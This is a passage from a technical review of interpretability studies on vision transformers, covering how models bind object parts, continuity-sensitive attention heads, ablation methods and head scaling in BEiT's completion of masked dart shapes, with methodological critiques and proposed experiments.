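CSS varied widely across 86 pretrained models, even among those with similar classification accuracy. A supervised ViT-B/16 with 76.35 percent accuracy on ImageNet had a CSS of 23.61 percent, while SigLIP, a ViT-B/16 trained on images and text, had 74.96 percent accuracy and a CSS of 77.78 percent. DINOv2-Base had a CSS of 61.11 percent. Networks restricted to small areas of the image scored between 1.38 and 5.5 percent, which suggests that recognizing edges where two pieces meet isn't enough for a high score. A second set of 1,440 pairs gave almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.99).

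To find where DINOv2-Base relates distant patches, the researchers restricted its attention in one layer at a time. Each patch could attend either only to patches within a distance of one or two, or only to patches farther away. The class token could always attend everywhere. Restricting patches to their neighbours lowered the CSS and changed the class token most strongly in the middle layers, while restricting them to distant patches had little effect. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

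This is stronger evidence than an attention map because the researchers changed the attention and measured the result. They also removed long-range attention from all layers before or after a given point, and the middle layers again mattered most. The same masks could be applied to a Kanizsa figure with a gap of several blank patches. If limiting attention to two patches in one layer removed the difference between aligned and rotated discs at the gap, that layer would be transmitting the necessary information.

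A separate analysis compared the activations for pairs of images. In EVA-CLIP G/14, a large model trained with text, early layers gave similar activations to images with the same pieces. Just after the midpoint, activations for images of the same animal became more similar, even when the pieces differed. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer affected how similar the activations were. This change did not occur in ResNet-50, whose CSS was 16.67 percent.

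Doshi and colleagues conclude that predicting pixels, as MAE does, isn't enough to produce this shift in the middle layers. That seems to conflict with MAE's high DiSRT scores. One possible explanation is that they tested an MAE classifier finetuned on ImageNet, and such finetuning lowered scores in DiSRT. But EVA-CLIP had also been finetuned and was still among the best, so finetuning can't explain the whole difference. The tasks also differ, since DiSRT only requires a model to distinguish intact from scrambled images, while CSS requires it to identify both objects. Keeping only the strongest activations greatly helped convolutional networks in DiSRT but did little for CSS in the ones Doshi and colleagues tried.

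### Separating position from content

An attention head may link two patches because of their positions, their content, or both. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (BFD, 2026) describes a way to distinguish these possibilities.

It begins by averaging activations over many photographs. At a given layer, the token of image $x$ at position $p$ becomes

$$\mathbf{a}_p(x)=\boldsymbol{\mu}+\boldsymbol{\pi}_p+\mathbf{c}_p(x).$$

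Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average over all images and positions, $\boldsymbol{\pi}_p$ is the average at position $p$ minus $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and the content $\mathbf{c}_p(x)$ is the remainder. Suppose one entry of the token is 5 in image A and 3 in image B at the first position, and −1 in image A and 1 in image B at the second. The overall average is 2. The averages at the two positions are 4 and 0, so the position effects are +2 and −2. The content of image A is then +1 at the first position and −1 at the second.

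"Position" here covers only what all images share. An edge in a particular patch of one image counts as content. The averages should therefore come from varied photographs. If they came from Kanizsa figures with discs always in the same places, the position effect would include the discs.

The second step splits the affinity. For a head with query and key matrices $\mathbf{W}_Q$ and $\mathbf{W}_K$, the unscaled affinity is $\mathbf{a}_i\mathbf{W}_Q\mathbf{W}_K^{\top}\mathbf{a}_j^{\top}$. Singular value decomposition rewrites the product of the two matrices as a sum of independent channels, which the paper calls modes:

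$$\mathbf{a}_i\mathbf{W}_Q\mathbf{W}_K^{\top}\mathbf{a}_j^{\top}=\sum_m \sigma_m\,(\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_m)(\mathbf{a}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_m).$$

Each mode compares one direction in the first token, $\mathbf{u}_m$, with one direction in the second, $\mathbf{v}_m$, and $\sigma_m$ is its strength. Because every token is a sum of parts, each mode divides further. Imagine a mode with strength 2. Along its directions, the first token has 0.5 from position and 1 from content, and the second has 1 from position and 3 from content. The total is 2 × 1.5 × 4 = 12, which divides as follows:

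| First token | Second token | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Position | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| Position | Content | 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 |
| Content | Position | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| Content | Content | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 |

The study applied this to a supervised ViT-B/16 and to DINOv2-Base, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In both models, most of the interaction was between content and content or between content and position. DINOv2 had more interaction between content and position than the supervised ViT in every layer. Individual modes and whole heads tended to specialize in one type of interaction.

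The models differed more in how they represented position. In the supervised model, the position effects began as a two-dimensional grid but had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5, while in DINOv2 they remained a grid throughout. A linear probe could identify a patch's position almost perfectly in the early layers of both models. Its accuracy stayed higher in the middle layers of DINOv2 than in those of the supervised model, but fell to about 20 percent in the last layers of both, still far above the chance level of about half a percent.

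To check the separation, the study trained the same kind of probe on content alone, and it performed at chance. This check is weaker than it looks, because subtracting each position's average leaves all positions with the same average, and a linear probe can't separate groups with equal averages. A nonlinear probe might still find position in the content.

The content changed steadily with depth in DINOv2 but stayed similar from early to late layers in the supervised model. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) combines these results with the anagram study and proposes that a model recognizes whole shapes when it preserves the spatial layout while attention adds context to each patch. The masking experiments support the role of context. Preserving the layout is a plausible cause but not a demonstrated one, because the evidence comes from comparing models that also differ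 in training data and other details.

### Which layers keep the arrangement

The studies measure different aspects of spatial arrangement, but their results by depth are partly consistent.

| Model | What the study measured | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformers | DiSRT score of each head (Li, Wen and colleagues) | Close to 100% in early layers, then falls |
| MAE | DiSRT score of each head | Almost steady |
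| CLIP and DINOv2 | DiSRT score of each head | Falls a little in the last few layers |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Layout of position effects (BFD) | Collapses almost to a line by layer 5 |
| DINOv2-Base | Layout of position effects | Stays two-dimensional |
| DINOv2-Base | Dependence on distant patches (Doshi and colleagues) | Strongest in the middle layers |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Similarity by pieces or by animal | Changes just after the midpoint |

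Supervised transformers lose spatial information earlier than self-supervised ones on both measures applied to them. DINOv2 retains the spatial layout into its middle layers, where attention to distant patches matters most, so these layers are good candidates for completing large shapes. A short illusory edge could first appear earlier, because it requires only the relation between two nearby inducers, and a head in the first layer can already attend to both.

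Separating position from content also shows why attention maps alone could miss completion. Position effects are the same for every image, so a head that relies only on position gives the same weights to aligned and rotated discs. For example, it might always move information to a gap patch from the patches three places to its left and right. The values it carried would still differ between the two figures, and the next MLP could use them to detect that two edges line up. A search for continuity heads, which attend along a contour, would miss such a head, so the search should also measure what each head writes at the gap and include interventions like those on L0H9 in BEiT.

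## Finding attention heads that follow a continuous contour

A continuity head is an attention head that attends more strongly from one patch to the next when a contour runs smoothly across the border between them. In *I Walk the Line*, Alexa Tartaglini and Michael Lepori looked for such heads in seven vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 12 heads. They tested whether binding depends on continuity, scored every head, and then removed the highest-scoring heads to see whether binding got worse. Layer numbers in this section start at zero.

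### Two identical blobs

Each test image shows two identical copies of a random, smooth-edged blob in a single colour on a plain background, so a probe can't distinguish them by shape or colour. The copies are 5 to 12 pixels apart, less than the width of a patch, so a patch on the facing edge of one blob has close neighbours in both. At every layer, Tartaglini and Lepori trained the quadratic probe, which compares two tokens, to classify whether two patches belong to the same blob.

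They then tested the probe on two scrambled versions of the images. In the rotated version, they rotated each patch that showed a blob by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Every patch kept its place and its pixels, but the pieces of outline no longer joined up. In the relocated version, they shuffled each blob's patches among the positions the blob occupied, without rotating them. They repeated the whole test with open curves, drawn as lines 6 pixels thick.

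The table gives the best accuracy at any layer, and the control column shows whichever scrambled version gave the higher value.

| Model | Blobs, whole | Blobs, control | Difference | Curves, whole | Curves, control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 85.1% | 6.1 | 86.9% | 76.3% | 10.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 11.5 | 97.3% | 80.7% | 16.6 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 87.3% | 11.7 | 95.3% | 79.2% | 16.1 |
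| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 95.5% | 84.7% | 10.8 | 89.4% | 77.7% | 11.7 |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 95.5% | 83.6% | 11.9 | 90.9% | 75.3% | 15.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 10.0 | 89.9% | 80.5% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90.4% | 82.8% | 7.6 | 87.2% | 76.0% | 11.2 |

Every model does better on whole shapes, so continuity contributes to binding in all of them. But the controls also score far above the 50.1 percent that comes from always giving the more common answer. On blobs, the probe keeps between 74 and 85 percent of its advantage over this baseline when the images are scrambled, so it must rely mostly on something other than continuity, such as the distance between the patches. Patches from the middle of a blob also look the same after any rotation.

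The rotated control doesn't always break the contour, because a half turn can leave a straight edge on almost the same line. This would make the difference too small. Scrambling, on the other hand, creates abrupt edges along the patch grid. The probe was trained only on intact shapes, so some of its errors may come from these unfamiliar edges, which would make the difference too large.

MAE's 99.0 percent is surprising because *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* tested the binding probe on a larger MAE model using photographs, and the probe barely beat the baseline. MAE's tokens apparently make it easy to tell which patches a plain outline encloses, but not which patches form a chair or a person.

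### The continuity sensitivity index

To score the heads, Tartaglini and Lepori used images with one blob. They chose a patch on the blob's border as the target and slid that square of the image past its neighbours. The outline was continuous at displacement 0, and the gap between its pieces grew as the square moved further in either direction. At each displacement, they measured how strongly the neighbouring border patches attended to the target and kept the largest weight. They repeated this for every border patch and averaged the results.

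A head might attend to the target just because it contains an edge. The control therefore shows the same target turned by 90 or 270 degrees, which keeps its pixels but breaks the contour. If $a(t)$ is the average for the upright target at displacement $t$, and $a_{\text{rot}}(t)$ is the average for the rotated one, the continuity sensitivity index is

$$S(t)=\max\left(1,\ \frac{a(t)}{a_{\text{rot}}(t)}\right).$$

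Suppose that, for one target, its two neighbours on the outline attend to it with weights of 0.30 and 0.22. After the rotation, the weights are 0.05 and 0.03. The largest values are 0.30 and 0.05, so with this target alone $S(0)$ is 0.30/0.05 = 6. Sliding the target might give these invented values:

| Displacement | Upright | Rotated | Ratio | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
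| 4 pixels either way | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 pixels either way | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 pixels either way | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The values form a hill when plotted against displacement, peaking at 0 and flattening out at 1 on both sides. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve. In every model, the highest-scoring heads had roughly bell-shaped curves, including head 10 of layer 1 in CLIP ViT-B/16, while the lowest-scoring heads did not.

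The tuning curve can distinguish heads that follow a contour from heads that just attend more to neighbours with edges in the same direction. Direction-matching heads would also have a high $S(0)$, because a quarter turn changes the direction of the target's edge as well as breaking the contour. Sliding the target breaks the alignment but keeps the direction, so these heads should score about the same over small displacements instead of peaking sharply at 0.

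The index has two limitations. It is a ratio, so a head whose weights rise from 0.0005 to 0.004 scores 8, even though 0.004 is less than an equal share of attention among 197 tokens. It also has a floor of 1, so it misses heads that attend more to a broken contour than to a continuous one. Such heads could be just as useful for separating two objects.

### Where the heads are

Most high-scoring heads lie in the first four layers, and their distribution roughly follows the accuracy of the binding probe.

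| Model | Layers with continuity heads | Binding-probe accuracy on blobs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 and B/32 | Mainly 1 and 2 | Peaks around the same layers |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | Most in layer 2 | Has risen by layer 2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Mainly before layer 4 | Peaks around layer 4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Some in later layers | Peaks later |
| DINOv2 and MAE | Up to layers 4 and 5 | Rises in these layers |

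Two untrained networks with the supervised models' architecture scored 1 in every layer except layer 0. Training therefore produces the continuity heads in later layers, but a high score in layer 0 may reflect only how the network converts pixels into tokens.

These layers come before the middle layers where DINOv2 depends most on distant patches. That makes sense, since this task only requires comparing adjacent patches.

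To check that the scores don't depend on blobs, Tartaglini and Lepori computed $S(0)$ again for the open curves and for outlined objects in ImageNet photographs. For each model, they correlated the 144 head scores between every pair of image sets. The correlation averaged 0.664, which is good agreement for such different images, but the reported p-values correspond to correlations ranging from about 0.29 to 0.86.

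Part of this agreement may come from differences between layers rather than between individual heads. Pooling two groups can create a correlation that exists in neither (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*). If late heads score about 1 on both blobs and photographs, and early heads score higher on both, the 144 scores will correlate even if different early heads stand out on each. Correlating the scores within each layer would show whether the same heads respond to blobs and to photographs. The photographs also have no tuning curves, because sliding a patch across a textured background creates unnatural edges. A preference for edges in the same direction therefore remains a possible explanation for the photograph scores.

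### Mean ablation

A head with a high index changes its attention with continuity, but the rest of the network may not use the result, so testing whether the head matters requires removing its contribution. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies of language models in which removing heads with strong attention patterns hardly changed performance.

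The simplest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero, but this can do too much damage. A head's output on image $x$ is its average output $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ plus a part $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$ that depends on the image. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation replaces the output with $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and so removes only $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$. Suppose one entry of a head's output is 4.3 for a continuous contour, 3.7 for a broken one and 4.0 on average. Both methods remove the difference between the two contours, but mean ablation changes the entry by only 0.3, while zeroing changes it by about 4 and gives later layers an input unlike any they have received.

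*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) shows how misleading zeroing can be. Zeroing the registers of a small DINOv3 model, which are extra learned tokens that belong to no part of the image, lowered classification accuracy from 62.0 to 25.4 percent. Replacing them with their averages, called mean ablation, left accuracy at 62.1 percent, so the model depended on those tokens having plausible values but not on their exact content. Mean ablation can still reveal that the model depends on image-specific content, since replacing the class token with its average lowered accuracy to 0.1 percent.

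The result depends on which images are averaged. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, recommends averaging over inputs with the same structure, separately for each token position. For the blob images, that would mean averaging over other blob images separately at each patch. *I Walk the Line* doesn't specify how its averages were computed.

### Removing the top five heads

For each layer they probed, Tartaglini and Lepori took the five heads with the highest $S(0)$ in the layers leading up to it, applied mean ablation to all five, and measured how much the probe's accuracy fell. If these heads matter because they track continuity, removing them should do more harm on whole shapes than on scrambled ones. The measure is therefore

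$$\text{selectivity}=\Delta_{\text{whole}}-\Delta_{\text{scrambled}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the fall in accuracy. If accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent on whole blobs and from 85 to 82 on scrambled ones, selectivity would be 10 − 3 = 7 points.

A small positive selectivity may be meaningless, because accuracy on whole shapes starts higher and can drop more. Suppose an ablation removes a fifth of the probe's accuracy above 50 percent. An accuracy of 95 percent then drops by 9 points and an accuracy of 85 percent drops by 7, so selectivity is 2 points even though the damage has nothing to do with continuity.

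For comparison, the researchers drew 20 random sets of five heads for each layer of each model, with the same number from each layer as in the continuity set. In every model, removing the continuity heads was typically more selective than removing random ones for at least one layer. This is a much weaker result than an effect throughout the network, and the researchers claim that the continuity heads play a role in binding in many of the models, but not all. They describe the results as "positive, but somewhat preliminary".

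The main comparison shows only the most selective layer of each model, which favours a positive result. The appendix plots the middle half of the random sets' selectivities. If the continuity heads were no different from random ones, they would still land above this range about a quarter of the time at any given layer. Over 12 independent layers, this would happen at least once with probability $1-0.75^{12}$, or about 97 percent. The layers aren't independent, since many of the same heads are removed each time, so the true chance is lower, but it is still too high to ignore. Makin and Orban de Xivry use the term circular analysis for selecting and testing a result on the same data. One remedy is to choose the layer on separate images. Another is to take the most selective layer for each random set too, and compare the maximum values.

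Other features of the test make a real effect harder to find. Many models have more than five plausible continuity heads, so some of the random sets probably include a few of them. When the top five are removed, the others may still do the same job. Kadem and Zheng explain that if two heads are redundant, removing just one has little effect, so their importance appears only when both are removed.

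Binding can also work without tracing an outline. Sabri and colleagues found heads in which the patches of one object tend to read from the same region of the image, which they call the object's attention address. Grouping patches by the part of the query that produces this pattern scored 0.615 at separating objects of the same category, where 1 is perfect. Grouping them by final-layer features scored 0.289. Such heads could keep two blobs apart even after the continuity heads are ablated.

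The evidence that some heads respond to continuity is fairly strong because it combines a matched control, tuning curves and several image sets. A role for these heads in binding is plausible, but the ablation results don't yet establish it.

### A drawn contour is not a completed one

In all these images, the target patch contains a drawn piece of contour. A high score means that a head's attention depends on whether two visible edges meet at a patch border. A head can score high without representing an edge where the image has none.

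People can also link visible pieces without filling in the space between them. In *Path Integration Reflects an Intermediate Representation in Contour Perception*, participants searched for paths made of separate striped elements. Elements that produced illusory contours did not make the paths easier to find. Participants saw illusory contours only when both the geometry and the surface colours were right. Similarly, a continuity head could help a model follow a dashed line even if the model represents nothing in the gaps.

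Li and colleagues came closer to testing filling in by hiding part of a contour from a masked autoencoder. They ranked the decoder's 128 heads on 24 images by swapping each head's activations between aligned and displaced contours. Zeroing the top 32 heads on 40 other images raised the error in the hidden patch from 0.056 to 0.081, almost as high as when the contour was displaced (0.082). Using separate images to choose and test the heads avoids circularity. But zeroing a quarter of the heads may harm reconstruction in general, as the researchers acknowledge, and the result concerns masked completion.

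### A proposed test with a gap

The following proposed experiment adapts the continuity index to illusory contours by making the target patch blank. No known study has carried it out.

The figure would be a Kanizsa square with gaps of 64 pixels. Discs with radii of 16, 24 and 32 pixels would make the drawn part of each side 33, 43 and 50 percent of its length. This proportion is called the support ratio, and *Perception of illusory contours in children and adults* notes that it strongly affects how clearly adults see the illusion. Any effect in the model should therefore grow with this ratio. The researcher would slide the discs at one end of a side, instead of the target, a few pixels at a time so that the two visible edges no longer line up. Discs with their notches facing outwards would be a further control.

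The index also has to measure attention in the opposite direction. The original index measures how strongly the neighbours attend to the target, which carries information out of the target patch. Completion requires information to enter the blank patch, so the new index would measure how strongly that patch attends to the discs.

Even then, attention weights would not be enough. In layer 0, the affinity between a blank patch and a disc depends only on those two patches, so it can't reflect whether the disc at the other end lines up, even if the MLP then compares the two discs. The researcher should therefore also train a probe on drawn edges to predict an edge's position and direction within a patch, then apply it unchanged to the blank patches.

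Last, the researcher would mean-ablate the heads, replacing their output at each position with its average over aligned and misaligned figures pooled together. The researcher would choose the heads and the layer using separate figures, and compare the result with ablating random sets of heads. If the probe detected an edge in the gap only for aligned discs, and ablation removed that edge but left the probe's response to drawn edges intact, the heads would be contributing to completion. If attention followed the alignment but the probe detected no edge, the heads would more likely be linking the discs without filling in the contour between them.

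## Changing a completion by scaling one attention head

Removing continuity heads only made a probe less accurate. Arnold and Gröbner report a more visible effect on masked completion in BEiT, where weakening a single attention head changes the shape the model produces in the hidden region.

### The masked dart

A dart is a four-sided shape with a notch, like an arrowhead. Its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around it, is a triangle. If $S$ is the dart, the notch is the part of the hull that the dart leaves out:

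$$M=\text{hull}(S)\setminus S.$$

Arnold and Gröbner drew 10,000 black darts on white, with random positions, orientations, sizes and angles. They hid the patches corresponding to $M$, and BEiT predicted a code for each hidden patch. White codes restore the notch (the concave completion), while black codes fill it to make a triangle (the convex completion). They report that BEiT reliably favours the triangle, but give no percentage.

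The patch grid complicates this test. For example, a hypothetical dart has its tip at (112, 40), its other outer corners at (40, 180) and (184, 180), and a notch that reaches up to (112, 120), measured in pixels from the top left. The notch has the area of about 17 patches but touches 32, of which only 8 lie entirely inside it. The other 24 are part black and part white in at least one of the two completions.

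The dart and the triangle differ only in $M$, so if BEiT saw none of these 32 patches, the visible pixels would be the same for both shapes. Arnold and Gröbner describe the test as a competition between local evidence for the notch and a global preference for convexity, but in this example the only visible evidence for the notch would be the position of the mask. If patches that $M$ only partly covers stayed visible, they would show pieces of the notch's edges. Arnold and Gröbner don't specify how they treat such patches, so it is unclear how much evidence the model overrides.

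The test also differs from the usual human test of convexity, in which people decide which side of a visible border is the figure. Here the black shape is the figure in both completions, and only its outline differs.

### Scores for layers and heads

To find out which parts of BEiT favour the triangle, Arnold and Gröbner apply direct logit attribution to the hidden patches, using the figure codes $\mathcal{T}_{\text{figure}}$ and ground codes $\mathcal{T}_{\text{ground}}$ described earlier. For a component $c$ with output $\mathbf{o}_c$, and a matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\mathcal{V}}$ that converts a vector into a score for every code,

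$$\text{Attribution}(c)=\left(\mathbf{o}_c^{\top}\mathbf{W}_{\mathcal{V}}\right)[\mathcal{T}_{\text{figure}}]-\left(\mathbf{o}_c^{\top}\mathbf{W}_{\mathcal{V}}\right)[\mathcal{T}_{\text{ground}}].$$

A positive value favours the triangle and a negative value favours the dart. The formula does not specify whether to add or average the scores within each set, and the choice can change the sign. Suppose a head gives scores of 0.3 each to two figure codes, and scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 to three ground codes. The averages are 0.30 and 0.23, which favours the triangle, but the sums are 0.6 and 0.7, which favours the dart.

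The median curve over the images for the residual stream stays near zero until the last layer, where it turns towards the triangle. The spread between images also grows sharply in that layer, partly because of a few outliers. Arnold and Gröbner suggest that the strength of the preference depends on the dart's geometry, such as how sharp its angles are.

Most heads in the early layers score close to zero, but L0H9 consistently makes a small contribution towards the triangle. In the later layers, heads push strongly in both directions, and L9H6 stands out for pushing towards the notch. Together, the heads favour the triangle. Arnold and Gröbner propose that L0H9 acts as an early "seed", a weak bias that determines the outcome when later heads push in opposite directions.

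### Gradual build-up and a sudden change

According to the abstract, the conflict "resolves abruptly in later layers", but according to the main text, the bias accumulates gradually through the whole network. These claims seem inconsistent because the residual stream is a running sum. If every layer pushed a little towards the black codes, the curve would climb steadily instead of staying flat.

Both claims can be true if the early layers store their information in a direction that the output layer doesn't use. Suppose a network has 12 layers, and each of the first 11 adds 0.1 to an entry that has no direct effect on the code scores. The last layer then raises the score for black by ten times the amount by which this entry exceeds 1. After 11 layers the entry is 1.1, so the last layer raises the score by 1. The curve stays at zero for 11 layers and then jumps, although the build-up was gradual.

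The same example shows how a weak early component could have a large effect. Multiplying the first layer's contribution by 0.3 limits the entry to 1.03 and lowers the final score from 1 to 0.3, even though direct attribution would give that layer a score of zero.

This is only a possible explanation, because a flat curve is equally consistent with no preference building up before the last layer. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to intervene in the middle layers or train probes there.

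Neither the attention outputs nor the MLP outputs showed a significant direct effect at any depth, which seems puzzling because together they make up everything that the last layer adds. The use of medians could explain this. Suppose that on three images the last layer's attention contributes 3, 0 and 0, and its MLP contributes 0, 3 and 0. Both medians are 0, but the totals are 3, 3 and 0, with a median of 3.

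### Scaling L0H9

To test whether L0H9 influences the completion, Arnold and Gröbner used activation scaling, which multiplies a head's output by a number $\alpha$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual:

$$\mathbf{o}_{\ell,h}\leftarrow\alpha\,\mathbf{o}_{\ell,h}.$$

A scaling factor $\alpha$ of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes it, values above 1 amplify it, and negative values reverse it. Several candidate heads were tested one at a time, with $\alpha$ from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

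Counting how often the most likely code changes would miss smaller shifts in probability, so they compared BEiT's predicted probabilities with two ideal targets, the triangle and the dart. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m=(p+q)/2$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}.$$

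The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The paper uses a similarity, which the invented example below assumes is 1 minus the divergence. The example has one hidden patch inside the notch and only two codes.

| | Probability of black | Probability of white | Similarity to triangle | Similarity to dart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
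| $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Arnold and Gröbner plot the two similarities against each other, so the diagonal separates predictions closer to the triangle from those closer to the dart. With L0H9 at full strength, the predictions cluster on the triangle's side. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.3 moves them across the diagonal and changes the reconstructed image from a solid triangle to a notched shape.

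A prediction can cross the diagonal without the model predicting the notch, because BEiT has many other codes and an intervention could shift probability to those. If black fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and white from 0.3 to 0.2, the prediction would cross the diagonal even though white had become less likely. The reconstructed notch in the paper's example counts against this explanation, but the paper should report the similarities themselves for all the images.

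### Other explanations for the shift

L0H9 is in the first layer, where no token yet contains information about more than one patch. BEiT replaces every hidden patch with the same learned vector, so hidden patches initially differ only in position. The head takes a weighted average of the tokens' values, so it can bring in how much black lies nearby, but it can't detect that two edges would meet or that a shape is convex. Later layers could work out convexity from what L0H9 supplies, but the head may simply bring the colour of nearby patches into the hidden region. If so, weakening it would make the region whiter, which on a black dart looks like a restored notch.

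Two controls would help to separate these explanations. One is to draw white darts on black. If L0H9 specifically promotes black, weakening it should no longer restore the notch. Li and colleagues included both contrasts among the 72 variants of their cross, so they could check that a preferred shape wasn't just a preferred colour. The other control is to hide patches in the middle of a large black square, where no outline needs completing. If weakening L0H9 makes those patches whiter too, the head affects how hidden patches are filled in general.

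Scaling may also give later layers an unusual input. It shrinks a head's average output too, the same problem that mean ablation avoids. In the earlier example of an entry that is 4.3 or 3.7, with an average of 4.0, multiplying by 0.3 gives 1.29 and 1.11, both far below anything the network normally produces. A safer version scales only the difference from the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$:

$$\mathbf{o}\leftarrow\boldsymbol{\mu}+\alpha(\mathbf{o}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

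This gives 4.09 and 3.91. Both versions shrink the difference between the images from 0.6 to 0.18, but the second keeps the values close to their usual range.

The choice of head and strength is also a concern, because Arnold and Gröbner chose L0H9 after inspecting the attribution scores and describe the outcome for only one head at one strength. A Base model has 144 heads, so testing each one at all 41 strengths would give 5,904 combinations, some of which would probably move the predictions across the diagonal by disrupting the network. They tested only some heads, but they don't report how many or the results for the others. They also don't report a comparison with random heads, a separate set of shapes for testing, or a numerical effect size.

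Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) introduced this form of scaling in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* and used a better procedure. They gave language models prompts with a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. They chose the head and the value of $\alpha$ on 200 examples and applied them to all 62,992. In the best case, multiplying one head by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to 88 percent and lowered the share of memorized answers to 4 percent. Making the model favour the memorized answer was harder, and the heads' effect did not necessarily carry over to other tasks. A similar test of L0H9 would involve choosing the head and $\alpha$ on darts, then applying them to other notched shapes, such as crescents or stars.

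That scaling the head worked also doesn't confirm its attribution score, which leaves out effects through later layers. Those effects might account for the whole change, and scaling a head with a score of zero might have had an even larger effect. Conversely, scaling a head that contributes to convex completion might have no effect, because other heads compensate.

The intervention is evidence that BEiT's completion of these darts depends on the output of L0H9. Arnold and Gröbner regard it as proof that the convexity preference is an active force in the model, which goes beyond the evidence. They acknowledge that they tested only one architecture on synthetic shapes.

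### Predicting hidden patches and seeing an edge

Even a fully controlled version of this experiment would not show that BEiT perceives an illusory contour. The masked dart is especially close to the model's training because its hidden notch is a connected hole, like many of the holes the model learned to fill. *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method that often hid patches in large connected blocks. *Teaching Matters* (2022), a comparison of training methods, reports that the hidden patches covered about 40 percent of each image.

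A model can predict a black triangle in a hidden notch because such shapes are common, even if it represents no edge when the notch is visible. People also see a dart as a dart when nothing covers the notch. For people, the closest equivalent to the masked dart is a dart with a card over its notch, which would test amodal completion.

L0H9 may play no part in illusory contours. In the dart experiment, the tokens that receive its output all start from the mask vector. No token in a Kanizsa figure starts from that vector, so the head's queries, and therefore its attention weights, could be quite different.

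### When the network uses what it encodes

Under the seeding hypothesis, an early layer supplies information that later layers use. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied such a sequence by intervening at successive layers. They fine-tuned vision transformers on two tasks. In the first, the model judged whether two objects had the same shape and colour. In the second, it saw two pairs of objects and judged whether both pairs showed the same relation, so two mismatched pairs counted as "same".

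In a CLIP ViT-B/16, attention within each object peaked at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the first task and layer 5 in the second. In the second task, attention between the pairs came next. The researchers call the within-object stage perceptual and the between-object stage relational. To test the perceptual stage, they replaced only the shape or colour information of one object with that from another image. In early layers, this changed the model's answer as if the object itself had changed. From layer 5 on, the replacement worked no better than chance.

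The second task gives the most useful result for studying completion. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to classify pairs as "same" or "different". Its accuracy peaked around layer 5 and stayed high to the end of the network. They then added the probe's "different" direction to the tokens of a "same" pair. At layer 5 this reliably made the model treat the pair as different, but in deeper layers it worked much less often. Adding the direction that matched the pair's actual relation had little effect, so the result didn't come from disturbing the tokens in general.

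The deeper layers thus still contained the information at those tokens, but changing it there no longer changed the answer, probably because the model had already passed it on. A completed contour could likewise remain decodable from the gap patches long after the rest of the network had used it. Intervening at only one late layer could then fail even if the model had relied on the contour earlier.

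The architecture alone doesn't produce these stages. DINOv2 showed them, but the original DINO didn't show them on the second task, and a network trained from scratch didn't show them on the first. Lepori and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the second task, and it scored 50.1 percent, which is chance. Rewarding it for both separating shape from colour and attending in stages raised its score to 94.1 percent, while either reward alone gave at most 54.4 percent. Fine-tuning on a comparison task may also encourage these stages, so a model that has never learned to compare objects might process Kanizsa discs differently.

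### Tracing connections between components

Scaling L0H9 changes its output for every later component at once, so it can't show which of them matters. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) presents Vi-CD, a method that intervenes on single connections. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. A circuit is a set of edges sufficient to preserve a particular behaviour.

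The method uses pairs of images. The clean image shows an object, such as a zebra, and in the corrupted image an inpainting model has replaced the object with plausible background. If $r_u(x)$ is the output of component $u$ on the clean image and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ its output on the corrupted one, a later component $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v=\sum_u\left[i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\right],$$

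where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Vi-CD goes through the edges one by one and discards those whose removal barely changes the score of the target class. To limit the work, it treats all the heads of a layer as a single receiver. That leaves about 2,000 edges in a network with 12 layers of 12 heads.

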